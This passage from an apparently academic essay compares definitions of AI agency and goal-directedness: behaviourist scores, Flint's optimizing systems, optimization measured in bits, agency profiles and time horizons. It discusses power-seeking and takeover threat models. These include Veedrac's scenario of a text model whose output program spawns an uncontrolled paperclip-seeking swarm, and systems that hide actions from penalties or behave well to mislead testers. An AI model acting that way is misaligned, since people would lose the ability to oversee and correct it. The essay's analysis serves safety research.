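The journey to the blue balloon shows that a system can be clumsy and still count as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there, even by a roundabout route. The result for the random journey is less reassuring, because neither description predicted that journey well, but the method has no third category and so gave "device" a probability of 0.92.

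On another journey the triangle moved along the walls, turning whenever it met one. The comparison strongly favoured the mechanical description. However, it was not quite fair to the goal description, because the observer considered only the four balloons as possible goals and left out avoiding walls, which might seem to explain the path.

On another journey, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The mechanical description beat every description with a fixed goal by a factor of more than a trillion. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change, the goal description beat the mechanical one by an even larger factor. So whether the same movements count as those of an agent or a device depends on whether the observer allows for a change of goal. Soares's definition is stricter, because under it a system that drifts from one target to another doesn't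 want either of them very much.

The calculation also depends on how complicated a mechanism the observer considers. A computer program that works out the best move towards a given goal is itself a mechanism. If the observer allows every possible program as a mechanical description, this one is included, and the mechanical account of an agent will never be much longer than the account in terms of goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run. But this can penalise mechanical descriptions so heavily that everything starts to look like an agent, so they propose a penalty on goals to compensate. The observer chooses how to balance the two penalties.

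### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. "The mouse wants cheese" could describe a perfect mouse or a careless one, so they consider every level of competence and keep the version that predicts best, which here expects the mouse to succeed 80 percent of the time. They then take the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to each thing the mouse did, and average the results:

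0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and so would a mouse that always ran away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from the cheese's position. A system that makes more choices can score higher because it gives an observer more evidence.

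An observer can use the score without knowing which goal to look for. For instance, someone might suspect that a video recommendation program is trying to change its users' tastes, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues search a class of possible goals and report the highest score among them. They tested this on a program in a small simulated world with a cliff and a target area. As they made the target area larger and easier to reach, the program's score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of aiming at it. Its highest score across all the goals stayed high, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the area and so looked as if it had a narrower goal.

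The score helps clarify Christiano's disagreement with the defenders of Soares. MacDermott and colleagues note that when a system follows instructions, the observer has to count the instruction as part of the goal. For example, a robot might be told "left" half the time and "right" half the time, and always obey. "It wants to be on the left" predicts its behaviour no better than chance, so the robot scores 0 for that goal. It scores the maximum of 0.69 for "It wants to be wherever it is told to be". Christiano is right that such a robot has no attachment to either side, but his opponents are right that it is goal-directed, because in the behaviourist sense it wants to follow its instructions.

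A high score doesn't show whether the system pursues something for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until next week for evidence, but behaviour alone may not reveal the distinction between a means and a final goal, which instrumental convergence depends on.

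A system's score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score if the observer counts its own actions as its goal, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal very little. If the observer leaves out the outcome the system is steering towards, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if a different first move takes them into different surroundings, which is one reason a score from familiar conditions may not apply in new ones.

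*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in this definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds a related problem in methods that look for goals inside a system, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The conclusion is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, who never claimed that their probability was independent of the observer, than for anyone who wants to use a score to decide whether a particular system is dangerous. A company and its critics could measure different outcomes and reach opposite verdicts.

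### Behaviourist usage in textbooks and law

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats agency as a matter of observable behaviour, but defines deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal representations suggest and what it outputs. A reader who accepts the definition of agency because it avoids claims about a machine's internals may still object to the definition of deception.

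Some legal scholars need a notion of goals because they want to deter AI systems directly. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a household's slow internet connection. After someone accepts, the assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Several of the programs no longer exist, and no company will admit to running the one that approved the connection.

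The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that the important question in such cases is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel and colleagues think this will not be enough, because AI systems make many decisions that no person reviews. They argue that a competent system will avoid behaviour that leads to a penalty if the penalty obstructs what the system is trying to achieve. They call this reasoning purely pragmatic, and it doesn't require the system to be conscious.

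A penalty works only on something whose goals last long enough for the penalty to matter. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to identify AI actors by their stable and coherent goals, which might belong to one program or a whole cluster. Christiano's point about prompts is a problem for this plan, because a fine will not deter an agent that has a different goal the next day. Soares's argument is another, because a system that is good at getting past obstacles might treat the fine as an obstacle and hide what it has done.

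### Where the behaviourist definition draws its lines

A thermostat keeps a room warm when the weather turns cold or someone opens a window, so in the behaviourist sense it wants warmth very weakly. It fails if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. AlphaZero wants checkmate much more strongly, but it can overcome only obstacles on the board. Both verdicts seem sensible, and they show that the definition separates dangerous systems from harmless ones only if we also specify which obstacles a system can overcome.

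A language model that answers one question and stops barely counts as an agent, because it meets few obstacles and its target changes with the next question. A coding agent built by putting the same model in a scaffold that lets it work for days clearly does count. An observer can check this by removing a tool the agent relies on and seeing whether it finds another way, which is the same kind of test as blocking the CoinRun agent's usual route. This doesn't settle whether the agent wants what the user asked for, since it might be steering towards a program that passes the user's tests, whether or not the program works.

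The automated supply chain can also count as an agent, because the definition doesn't require a single machine to be in charge. If goods keep arriving when suppliers fail and ports close, the chain as a whole counts as wanting deliveries in the behaviourist sense. But someone first has to decide which firms and programs belong to the chain and which outcome to look for. If the chain settled into a different pattern after every shock, it would have no constant target and so would not be an agent, even if people had lost all control over it.

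The behaviourist view therefore reaches the first grade of goal-freedom, because it doesn't require goals as mental states. Rehak could agree that a coding agent gets past obstacles and still deny that it has any intentions. MacDermott and colleagues partly reach the second grade. Their method can show that a system is goal-directed before anyone has guessed its goal, but the observer still has to supply a class of goals to search. The view can't reach the third grade, because it defines agency as repeatedly returning to a target outcome, so the definition has to include one.

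## Optimization described without picking out an agent

The behaviourist definition still requires something that wants, even if that thing is a whole supply chain. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that describes a whole physical system, including whatever the system acts on, without singling out an agent inside it.

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of configurations into a small target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is one possible arrangement of everything in the system, and the configuration space is the set of all of them. The basin of attraction is the larger set of configurations from which the system reaches the target set. If a disturbance moves the system to another part of the basin, the system must still reach the target set.

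Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by looking for the number *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. It starts with a guess of 1 and keeps adjusting it in the direction that reduces this quantity. With a small step size, its guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.33, 1.39, 1.41. If someone overwrites the guess with 0.5 halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. But if someone changes the guess to −1, which is outside the basin, the program settles at −1.41 instead.

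Billiard balls bouncing around a table fail Flint's definition, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

### With and without a separate optimizer

A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, even if someone pushes it on the way down. Flint counts the ball and the valley together as an optimizing system, but a weak one, because a fence across the slope would stop the ball. If a robot is added to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the fence, so the ball reaches the bottom despite many more disturbances. The system with the robot also divides naturally into an optimizer, the robot, and the thing it optimizes, the position of the ball.

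The robot also adds weaknesses. Changing a single memory cell might disable it or make it carry the ball to the top of the hill. Flint calls a system retargetable if a tiny change like this can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. The ball alone is not retargetable, because no tiny change will make it roll somewhere else.

A tree has no separate optimizer. Flint imagines a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and one tree. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree is fully grown. There are many of these, but they are a minute fraction of all the ways to arrange the same atoms. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing, and it can sprout again even from a stump.

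Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it is not the optimizer here because it is not a part of the sealed region that makes this tree grow. DNA is also hard to single out as the optimizer. Almost every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few makes little difference, and a strand of DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell.

Flint concludes that dividing a system into agent and environment is a useful way to describe some optimizing systems, but that a system can optimize without such a division. A puzzle from the AI researcher Daniel Filan supports this. A person who is busy making money would stop if their liver failed, which raises the question of whether the liver is an optimizer of their income. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, that the liver is necessary to it, and that there is nothing further to find out. Asking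 which part is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Flint suggests that people look for a central mind with intentions because they believe they have one themselves.

This vocabulary can also describe an existential catastrophe that involves no hostile agent. Life on Earth is an optimizing system, and a catastrophe is a disturbance that permanently pushes it out of its basin of attraction. This description gives no reason to expect such a disturbance. Flint's separate argument for AI risk starts from the growth of human power instead.

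### Counting optimization in bits

Flint's definition concerns how well a system recovers, and says less about how small a target it hits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI risk, had already proposed a measure of that in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst. One finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and takes minus its base-2 logarithm:

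bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system reliably produces one of the best 4. Those 4 are 1/256 of the outcomes, and −log₂(1/256) = 8, so this takes 8 bits of optimization. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are good enough: producing one from the better half would take 1 bit, and producing the single best would take 10.

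The ranking may be somebody's preference, but the mathematics requires only an order. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, cautions against reading too much into the word "preference" here.

Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares the result with what would have happened by default, for example if the system had done nothing. If a ball has a 50 percent chance of reaching the bottom of a valley by itself, a robot that gets it there every time contributes only 1 bit of optimization.

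A lucky outcome can score high on the measure without meeting Flint's definition. A lottery winner who beats odds of one in 16 million scores about 24 bits but has no tendency to win again. Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that something was optimizing. One reader objected that this depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer nearby would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance alone produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries.

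A high optimisation score doesn't show that the task was hard. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first button scores far more bits but takes no more skill. The ranking of outcomes also ignores how much better one is than the next, and the post ends without a satisfactory way to include this.

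### Choices left to the observer

A badly chosen configuration space can make a weak system look powerful. One reader of Flint's proposal suggested adding dummy dimensions, extra variables that do nothing except return to zero at every step. The basin can then grow without limit while the target set stays the same size. The reader also mentioned a program that only sets a variable to zero. If the variable starts at a random 8-bit value, the program reaches one value out of 256 and scores 8 bits. With a 64-bit variable it scores 64 bits, though the task is no harder. The reader proposed using the simplest configuration space that fits the system, but two observers might still disagree about which one that is.

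"Smaller" is also unclear when there are infinitely many configurations. A narrow interval around the square root of two contains as many numbers as there are positive numbers altogether, so if we count, the target set is no smaller than the basin. DragonGod's *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* proposes comparing probabilities instead. This also helps in finite cases. If a system would end up in one particular configuration 90 percent of the time anyway, getting it there scores only −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits, however many other configurations exist.

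The same approach works for a continuous range. In an example from the *draft introduction to optimization*, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely and lower numbers rank higher. Reaching 1/256 then scores 8 bits, and reaching exactly 0 scores infinitely many. The draft's justification for the infinite score is that the result would be infinitely surprising.

Physics raises a deeper problem, because Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed. The laws of physics are reversible at the level of individual particles, so two different starting states of a closed system never lead to the same final state. The number of possible states of the whole system therefore never shrinks. If the system could have started in any of 256 states, it has 256 possible final states.

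Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explains how optimization can narrow the range of possibilities for one part of a system while the rest compensates. Suppose bricks start in one of 256 equally likely arrangements, and builders turn any of them into the same house. This removes 8 bits of uncertainty about the bricks. Waste heat can carry that uncertainty into the air, or the builders' memories can record where the bricks were. If the builders already had such a record, they can use it without adding uncertainty anywhere else. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or considering only a limited period, because everything in a sealed chamber eventually decays.

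These replies save the definition, but an observer still has to decide which part of the system matters and which outcomes count as the target. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. Another reader pointed out that drag slowly brings satellites down. If the target is wreckage on the ground, the same satellite is an optimizing system. *Defining optimization*, from the same wiki, describes the extreme case, in which someone looks at what happened and then declares that exact outcome the target.

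An observer's freedom to choose the target has limits. Flint's system has to return to the same target after a disturbance, which rules out many targets that an observer might invent afterwards. For Yudkowsky, supposing a target should shorten the full description of events. If 30 coin flips give a jumbled sequence and someone says that a mind wanted exactly that one, the result scores 30 bits. But specifying the sequence also takes 30 bits, so the supposition explains nothing.

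A system can reliably reach a target that is easy to state but of no interest to anyone. The temperature of a metal bar, for example, will even out from almost any starting distribution of heat. *Defining optimization* accepts that such systems optimize and treats agents as the more interesting cases. Flint's definition achieves only the first grade of goal-freedom, because it removes the agent but keeps the target. Measures of a system's influence can omit the target too.

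A reviewer of Flint's proposal thought this breadth made it a poor guide to AI risk. Bacteria tend towards infection and runaway global warming tends towards higher temperatures, but protecting people from them takes quite different measures from controlling an AI system. The reviewer argued that an agent has to learn as well as optimize, so that it can steer events in many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer also asked for an example of an AI system that optimizes without being an agent, since Flint's only example of such an optimizer was a tree.

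### A text predictor and a request for paperclips

One candidate is a system that does nothing but give excellent answers, but it doesn't fit Flint's definition well. A program that solves an equation in a single calculation has no running guess for anyone to disturb, yet its answer can score as many bits as an answer another program found by searching.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by Veedrac, argues for AI risk through a story about a model that only predicts text. The model has better intuition than any human, but it has no wants, keeps no memory between answers, and can manage only about ten seconds of coherent thought at a time. When its user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it outputs a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas,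 prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

The user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed, or ordered a large number of paperclips. Or one of its many calls to the model might have detected that the attempts were badly coordinated and produced a better version of the program, which later calls improved again. The result would be a growing swarm of programs working to get paperclips, even though the model they relied on had not changed and had never wanted paperclips.

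Training made the model good at giving effective answers, and a program that keeps generating and trying out ideas is an effective answer, so the model can produce one without a hidden motive. Veedrac calls this quality "optimality" and considers it the source of the danger. A system that is extremely good at general tasks makes dangerous things attainable, and agents are among the most useful of them. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling another model. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the best advice might involve self-replicating machines that could kill everyone after one wrong instruction.

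The request for paperclips supplies a target, but the model doesn't have to pursue it, so Rehak could accept the story without attributing intentions to the model. The story also makes a system like the Scientist AI look less safe, because the user only asks a question and the answer turns out to be an agent, even though nobody was trying to build one.

The first half of the story is no longer unusual, since the short program is a crude scaffold and developers now build much better ones on purpose. The second half is harder to assess, because Veedrac doesn't say how capable the model would have to be before the programs got out of control. The user's decision not to run the code also matters. Veedrac agrees that it is easier to hold back when no agent is involved, so a model that only answers questions has an advantage as long as people check its answers before acting on them.

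The number of bits alone doesn't measure how dangerous an answer is. A program scores about 20 bits whether it finds the one good chess move sequence in a million or the one virus design in a million that would start a pandemic. A reader of the essay made a similar point about an extremely precise measurement, which is only a number on paper. Veedrac replied that the measurement is safe because the task leaves little room for optimization. The argument is therefore about open-ended requests, where many kinds of plan could count as a good answer.

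### Whether agency and optimization are independent

One reader summarised the essay as claiming that agency is independent of optimization power, and Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. On this view, a system could be very good at finding plans but have no tendency to carry them out, while a script that is bad at planning could carry out whatever plan it received.

A critic in the discussion called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. Like Soares, the critic thought real projects require thinking along the way, so a system needs agency for more than executing a finished plan. The critic also found the essay closer to a story than an argument.

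Veedrac answered that the model in the story produces each step on demand, given what has happened so far, instead of planning everything in advance. Veedrac also distinguished thinking of a good next step from taking it. The answer is right about the model by itself. Someone can tell a chess player every move without touching a piece. But the model and the script together make an agent, as a language model and its scaffold do.

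Veedrac's essay needs only the claim that a model can supply the intelligence for a dangerous agent without having any aims of its own. This doesn't require optimization power and agency to be fully independent, and the essay's own argument suggests they aren't. If the most effective answers to open-ended requests tend to involve agents, then more optimization power makes agents more likely. The critic's objection doesn't refute Veedrac's claim, but it does undermine the hope that developers could keep increasing a model's optimization power and deal with agency separately.

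### How the five systems compare

Flint's definition applies to each of the five systems together with its surroundings.

| System | Does it return to a target after a disturbance? | Does a separate part do the optimizing? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, heater and room | Yes, unless someone changes the wiring | Yes, the thermostat and heater |
| AlphaZero and a board game | Yes, if the disturbance is a legal move | Yes, the program |
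| Language model that answers one question | No, because it stops after answering | No |
| Coding agent and its files | Yes, if it can repair the damage | Yes, the model and scaffold together |
| Automated supply chain | Yes, if deliveries resume after a shock | No |

The thermostat and the coding agent both qualify, so an observer has to compare how many kinds of disturbance each can handle. Both are also easy to retarget, the thermostat with a dial and the agent with a new prompt. The language model doesn't qualify, although the danger Veedrac describes begins with such a model. The measure in bits does apply to the model, provided someone can rank its possible answers and estimate how good an answer would be by default.

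Flint's approach helps most with the supply chain, which resembles the tree. We can ask which disturbances the chain can absorb without first identifying a firm or program in charge. A regulator's order to stop shipping is one such disturbance. A chain that keeps goods moving when ports close may also keep them moving despite the order, even if no program in it was built to resist regulators.

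## Agency as a profile of capacities

Flint's definition lets an observer study a supply chain without finding an agent inside it, but the observer still has to choose a target. Functional accounts define agency by what a system can do, and some of them do not require a target. AI researchers have long used "agent" in a similar way. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) observes that these researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, and sees a tension between this usage and the philosophical one.

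### Agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) ask whether software could do good or evil without mental states or free will. They offer three criteria for agency. A system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes.

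*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that would seem to qualify as an agent. It turns itself on or off as the dust level varies, sets off now and then to check the floor, and learns a map of the room by wandering around it.

Whether a system counts as adaptable depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. Suppose a user corrects a language model and it avoids the mistake for the rest of the conversation. The model is adaptable to an observer who considers only the conversation, because its responses change. It is not adaptable to one who considers only the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because these stay fixed while people use the model.

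None of the three criteria refers to an outcome, so this definition reaches the third grade of goal-freedom. Rehak could apply it without attributing any intention to a machine. But the vacuum cleaner is not a threat, and knowing that a system meets the criteria tells us little about how much it could do or how it would respond to being switched off.

Floridi has since argued more broadly that AI is a new form of agency. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) summarises a 2026 chapter in which Floridi contrasts the standard view with a functionalist one that places agency on a spectrum. The simplest agents need only interactivity, more sophisticated ones add autonomy and adaptability, and mental states come last. Floridi thinks AI is new because it separates acting successfully from being intelligent. The Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence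 is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of Floridi's lectures, describes systems that solve problems and have significant consequences without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. The philosopher van Lier, who disagrees with part of this view, quotes Floridi as calling language models "intelligence-free agents".

A reader who agrees with Floridi that machines don't think can still accept part of Carlsmith's first premise, since outperforming experts at research or persuasion is judged by results. Carlsmith's other two properties are harder to reconcile with Floridi's view, because planning with an accurate model of the world looks a lot like the understanding that Floridi says AI lacks.

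In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca objects that an octopus's tentacle also meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system lies in its tentacles. When a tentacle fetches an object, its own nerves determine where it bends, without instructions from the brain, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Yet Figà-Talamanca thinks we shouldn't call the tentacle an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. On this view, AI systems likewise have agency only in relation to the people who use them or the wider system around them.

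Even if the objection is right and agency belongs to the larger system, the part is no less capable. If a company's ordering software acts only as part of a supply chain, regulators have more reason to assess the chain, but they still need to know what the software can do.

### Dung's five dimensions

A yes-or-no test for agency can put a vacuum cleaner and a coding agent in the same class. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) proposes treating agency as a matter of degree, considering how little a system needs to be told about how to achieve a goal, how directly it affects the world, how goal-directed it is, and how far ahead it plans.

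The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts some of these ideas and describes each system by an agency profile with five dimensions.

| Dimension | Basic form | More demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Attributing a goal helps to predict the system | It chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge |
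| Efficacy | It controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | It changes the physical world without help or supervision |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs that it can combine and revise | It reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

One system can score higher than another on planning and lower on efficacy. Dung says a system has more agency overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked overall.

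Dung follows Dennett on the basic form of goal-directedness. A chess program has some, because assuming that it is trying to capture the queen can help an opponent predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, so it has none.

The more demanding form concerns how a system chooses, and psychologists can test for it in animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant. A rat that represents the outcome of pressing the lever will press less, whereas a rat acting from habit will keep pressing. Dung thinks researchers can distinguish the two kinds of control in AI systems by similar experiments or by examining the algorithm.

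The profile treats intentionality, which is close to the standard view of agency, as one of five dimensions. Someone who thinks machines have no beliefs can score every machine zero on intentionality and still compare their autonomy and planning. This makes the profile more acceptable to sceptics than a definition that requires all five capacities. But they still have to accept goals in Dennett's sense, so the profile as a whole reaches only the first grade of goal-freedom.

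### How each dimension bears on power-seeking

Dung connects four of the dimensions to the danger Carlsmith describes. Without goal-directedness, a system may gain some power by accident, but it won't systematically accumulate it. Without autonomy, it can't act against its users for long once they notice, because it depends on their prompts. Without efficacy, it needs people to carry out its actions, and they can stop helping. Without the ability to plan, it is unlikely to disempower humanity, because that would probably take many steps in the right order.

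The effect of intentionality on risk is unclear. A system that can reflect on its goals and revise them might be harder to predict and control, but it might also see reasons not to seize power.

A low score on autonomy or efficacy doesn't make a system safe. Dung points out that people could deliberately use such a system to harm others, that it could deceive the people it deals with, and that it might find ways to become more autonomous. For example, the question-answering model in Veedrac's story gains both autonomy and efficacy as soon as someone runs the program it has written.

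In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes a more familiar harm from a system with little autonomy. Crook rates a video recommendation program, which is rewarded in training for the time people spend watching, on eight dimensions. The program scores high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It scores low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only in response to its users, and very low on embodiment.

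Crook argues that this combination is risky because people recognise agents partly by features the program lacks, such as a body and the ability to move by itself, so they are less likely to be on their guard. Meanwhile, its flexibility and learning make it good at keeping them watching at the expense of goals they would endorse on reflection, such as good health or a successful career. Crook's main example of the resulting harm is digital addiction. This is far less severe than humanity's permanent disempowerment, but the program can contribute to it with only a list of suggestions.

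### A robot that moves at random

Dung thinks a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions and so is not an agent. This is plausible for planning and intentionality, because a plan is a plan to achieve something, and reasons for acting usually depend on what one is trying to do.

Autonomy and efficacy are different, as Dung's example of a robot that chooses its movements entirely at random illustrates. The robot needs no prompting and can affect its surroundings without help. Dung concedes that, strictly speaking, it may behave autonomously and efficaciously. He still scores it zero on both because its behaviour has no systematic purpose, and because real independence arguably requires pursuing one's own goals.

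This reply mostly concerns how to use the word "agency". An engineer could measure how long the robot runs without help and how hard its arm can hit, and factory managers would want both measurements before installing it. If efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human carrying out the action, the robot has it. Autonomy and efficacy can then reach the third grade of goal-freedom, even though Dung's full profile does not.

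The example supports Dung better on power-seeking. Suppose taking control of a machine requires ten correct moves in a row, and the robot picks randomly from four moves each time. It will get the sequence right about once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 attempts, and its next move may undo the result. If someone locks it in a room, it will not look for another way out.

But the random robot lacks both skill and goals, so the example doesn't show which of the two matters for power-seeking. A more useful test would be a competent system that does whatever it is told, like the obedient robot of MacDermott and colleagues. Dung could still call that robot goal-directed, as MacDermott and colleagues do. On Dennett's view, we can probably predict almost any system that does something reliably by attributing some goal to it. Dung's condition therefore excludes the random robot but does little to identify which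 capable systems are dangerous.

### Grading the five systems

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) developed profiles that regulators could use, with four dimensions graded from 0 to 5. *Nature* published a later version in August 2026. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, lists the same four dimensions.

Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Its levels come from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars and range from complete dependence on a person to doing every task without oversight. Generality ranges from a single speciality, such as one game, to every cognitive task people can do.

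Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system scores 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, plus 0 if its environment is simulated, 1 if it affects the real world only through people, or 2 if it acts on the physical world directly. A system that can only observe scores 0. Comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 3 + 2 = 5.

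Goal complexity starts at level 0, where a system has no goal and, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, is not an agent. The higher levels range from pursuing one goal directly, to balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit.

They rated AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which are similar to three of the five test systems. In the table, the chatbot has ChatGPT-3.5's ratings and the coding agent has Claude's. AlphaZero is rated one point higher than AlphaGo for generality because it plays several board games. The ratings for the thermostat and the supply chain are estimates based on the definitions of the levels.

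| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Language model that answers one question | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Automated supply chain | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 0 or 4 | 2 |

The profiles capture differences that a yes-or-no definition misses. For example, the coding agent has much greater generality than the thermostat and can pursue more complex goals. Connecting a language model to tools can raise its efficacy without changing the model, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing systems in each setting where people use them. The 2025 ratings also become outdated quickly. A coding agent that works for days without help could reach level 4 for autonomy, which requires a system to do everything by itself in certain circumstances.

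The efficacy scale produces some odd results. A thermostat has only a small effect, but it acts on the physical world, so it scores 1 + 2 = 3. That is more than the language model and the same as the coding agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo 1 because the rules of Go constrain it, but someone who counted mastery of the board as comprehensive control would give it 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance and suggest that it might also need to include the speed, scale and reversibility of a system's effects.

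The supply chain causes a more serious problem because its level of goal complexity depends on whether we say it has a goal. If we say it aims to keep goods moving, its many coordinated subgoals put it at level 4. If we deny that it has a goal, it falls to level 0 and no longer counts as an agent, although it moves just as many goods. A regulator who ignored the chain because it was at level 0 would overlook its high autonomy and efficacy.

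Researchers also use "autonomy" in different ways. Dung gives an unaided language model no autonomy because it waits for a prompt, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5's autonomy at 2 because it can work out an answer by itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. Their five levels depend on whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A company could therefore limit a very capable agent's autonomy by requiring a person to approve its actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses the word only for automation without a person in the loop and expressly excludes independent volition, so a sceptic about machine minds could accept its usage.

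### The time horizon

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals from the length of the tasks it can do. They cite Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who introduced a measure called the time horizon. Unlike goal complexity, the time horizon can be calculated without attributing a goal to the system.

The testers first find out how long each task takes a skilled person. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and the testers fit a curve to show how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In a simple version of the curve,

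chance of success = *h* / (*h* + *t*),

where *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a skilled person needs. With *h* = 16, Levine's figure for May 2026, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of success on a sixteen-hour task, 80 percent on a four-hour task and 20 percent on a 64-hour task. To succeed 99 percent of the time, the system would have to stick to tasks of about ten minutes.

A horizon of sixteen hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the system itself may work much faster or more slowly. The result also depends on the scaffold the system uses and on which people are timed. Someone familiar with a company's code may repair it far faster than an equally skilled newcomer, so the same task could count as short or long. The tasks are mostly in software, where solutions are relatively easy to check, and a system that does well on them may do much worse at negotiating a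 contract or running a laboratory.

A longer horizon doesn't by itself show that a system is more likely to resist being stopped. That inference also depends on Soares's argument about obstacles.

### A proposal to limit agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025) think that tests of task completion, including those by Kwa and colleagues, conflate agency with intelligence. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they propose measuring three other properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, such as always favouring one kind of solution whatever the task requires. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking a person. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its strategy after its first attempts fail.

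Boddy and Joseph want to read these properties from the numbers inside the system's neural network as it runs. They expect this to be more reliable than watching its behaviour, because a system might behave well to mislead its testers. Researchers would train a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property such as persistence from the network's internal activity. Training a second probe would give a direction, *v*, in which the activity changes as the property increases. They could then adjust the property by replacing the activity *h* at some point in the network with

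*h* + α*v*.

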